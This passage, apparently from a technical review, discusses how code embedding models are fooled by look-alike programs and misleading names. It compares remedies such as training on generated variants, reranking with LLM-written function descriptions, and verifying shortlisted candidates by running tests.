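The trained model rejected three-quarters of the look-alikes and still accepted every matching pair. But it improved just as much on programs that neither looked nor behaved alike, so part of the improvement came from a wider spread of scores, which moved non-matches below a badly placed threshold. Li and colleagues also tested a stronger model, bge-en-icl, at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Training raised its average accuracy at every threshold, so a badly placed threshold can't explain all of the improvement. Comparing AUC before and after training would show how much better the model became at ranking matching pairs above non-matching ones.

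They also compared their method, training on generated variants, with training on rule-based rewrites. bge-en-icl rejected 3% of the look-alikes before training, 10% after training on the rule-based rewrites, and 54% after training on the generated variants. This would be expected if a model needs examples of look-alikes to learn to reject them.

The benefit outside this test was small. Adding the generated variants to ordinary training raised bge-en-icl's score from 94.3 to 95.6 on POJ-104, where the task is to find programs that solve the same problem. On another code-to-code search task, it raised accuracy from 42.3% to 43.4%. Neither task was built around look-alikes, so look-alikes may have caused few errors in either.

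The look-alikes are also much less subtle than C. The instructions required "absolutely different core functionality", so a model could learn to notice a change of purpose and still miss a change of one character. Li and colleagues split the variants into training and test sets at a ratio of three to one but don't say whether they kept all variants of a problem in the same set, so some of the gain may depend on the model having seen the test problems in training. Running the trained models on the single-character faults in *ExecRetrieval* would be a good test of both points.

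### Adding descriptions to the code

Gupta and colleagues left the embedding model alone and gave it more text to compare. Their method first searches as usual. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then writes a description of under 100 words for each function on the shortlist. The method embeds the description, compares it with the query, and combines the two similarity scores:

$$\text{score}=0.3\,s_{\text{code}}+0.7\,s_{\text{description}}$$

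In the earlier example of a query for a string of numbers, the code scores were 0.486 for the right function and 0.540 for a wrong one. Their descriptions scored 0.726 and 0.559. The combined scores are 0.654 for the right function and 0.554 for the wrong one, and the right function rises from 18th place to first.

The table shows how often the right function came first with GIST-large as the embedding model:

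| Text masked | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after | MBPP, before | MBPP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstrings and comments | 98.8% | 98.8% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Also function names | 54.3% | 69.5% | 22.0% | 36.8% |
| Also variable names | 18.9% | 31.7% | 9.0% | 18.4% |

Descriptions written by a language model help with functions that do the right thing but lack the usual names, because they add new words for the query to match. Gupta and colleagues counted the words that each query shared with the code and with the descriptions. On masked MBPP code, the right function shared fewer words with the query than the best-matching wrong function did, but its description shared more than the wrong function's description. The language model works out what the code does and describes it, and the embedding model then matches words as before. Its embedding of the code is unchanged, so it still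 depends on names as much as it did.

The method can also only reorder functions that the first search found. With everything masked, the share of HumanEval queries with the right function in the top ten rose only from 42.7% to 46.3%. The descriptions also depend on the language model interpreting the code correctly. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, false names shifted models' summaries towards the wrong meaning, so a description of C might well mention even numbers.

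Descriptions can help with ordinary names too. In a separate experiment on 300 real software problems, Gupta and colleagues added a short description to each file in a project's directory listing. The share of problems for which GPT-4o's list included the files that needed changing rose from 79% to 86%. The share it solved rose much less, from 24.3% to 26.0%, or about five more problems.

### Embeddings for the shortlist, tests for the decision

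Running the programs avoids the problem of names almost entirely, since a test gives the same result whatever the variables are called. Testing can accept B and reject C, a combination that is hard to achieve with the training methods. But comparing every pair among 10,000 programs takes nearly 50 million comparisons, while an embedding model processes each program once. A sensible approach is to use embeddings to find a few candidates and tests to choose between them.

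Kapoor and Khan's results suit this arrangement well. Gemini Embedding 2 usually ranked a faulty function first, but its top ten always contained a correct one, so running the benchmark's tests on those ten would find a correct function every time. With a limit of five seconds per candidate, this would take at most 50 seconds per query, compared with up to about six and a half hours for the whole collection of 4,694 functions. Most short functions would finish far sooner.

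That result is perfect because the same tests define which functions are correct. Someone searching a real repository often has no tests, and a faulty function may pass a few hastily written ones, as C does with the list [1, 3, 4]. Tests also assume a particular interface. A function that adds even numbers but takes its input as text would fail a test written for A, even if it needed only a small change to pass.

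Running unfamiliar code is also risky. Kapoor and Khan ran each program in a separate process, but nothing prevented it from reading files or using the network, and they advise against using their system on untrusted code. Code that depends on a database or the rest of a large project may be impractical to run.

Names still matter at the first stage, because testing can't find a function that the search has left out. In *CLARC*'s Group 2, Voyage-code-3 placed the right function first for 57% of queries with random names and in the top five for 86%. OpenAI's large text model placed it in the top five for only 39%. With a model like Voyage-code-3, a somewhat longer shortlist can make up for much of the dependence on names, though it requires a few more test runs. With the weaker model, most of the right functions would not be tested unless the shortlist were much longer.
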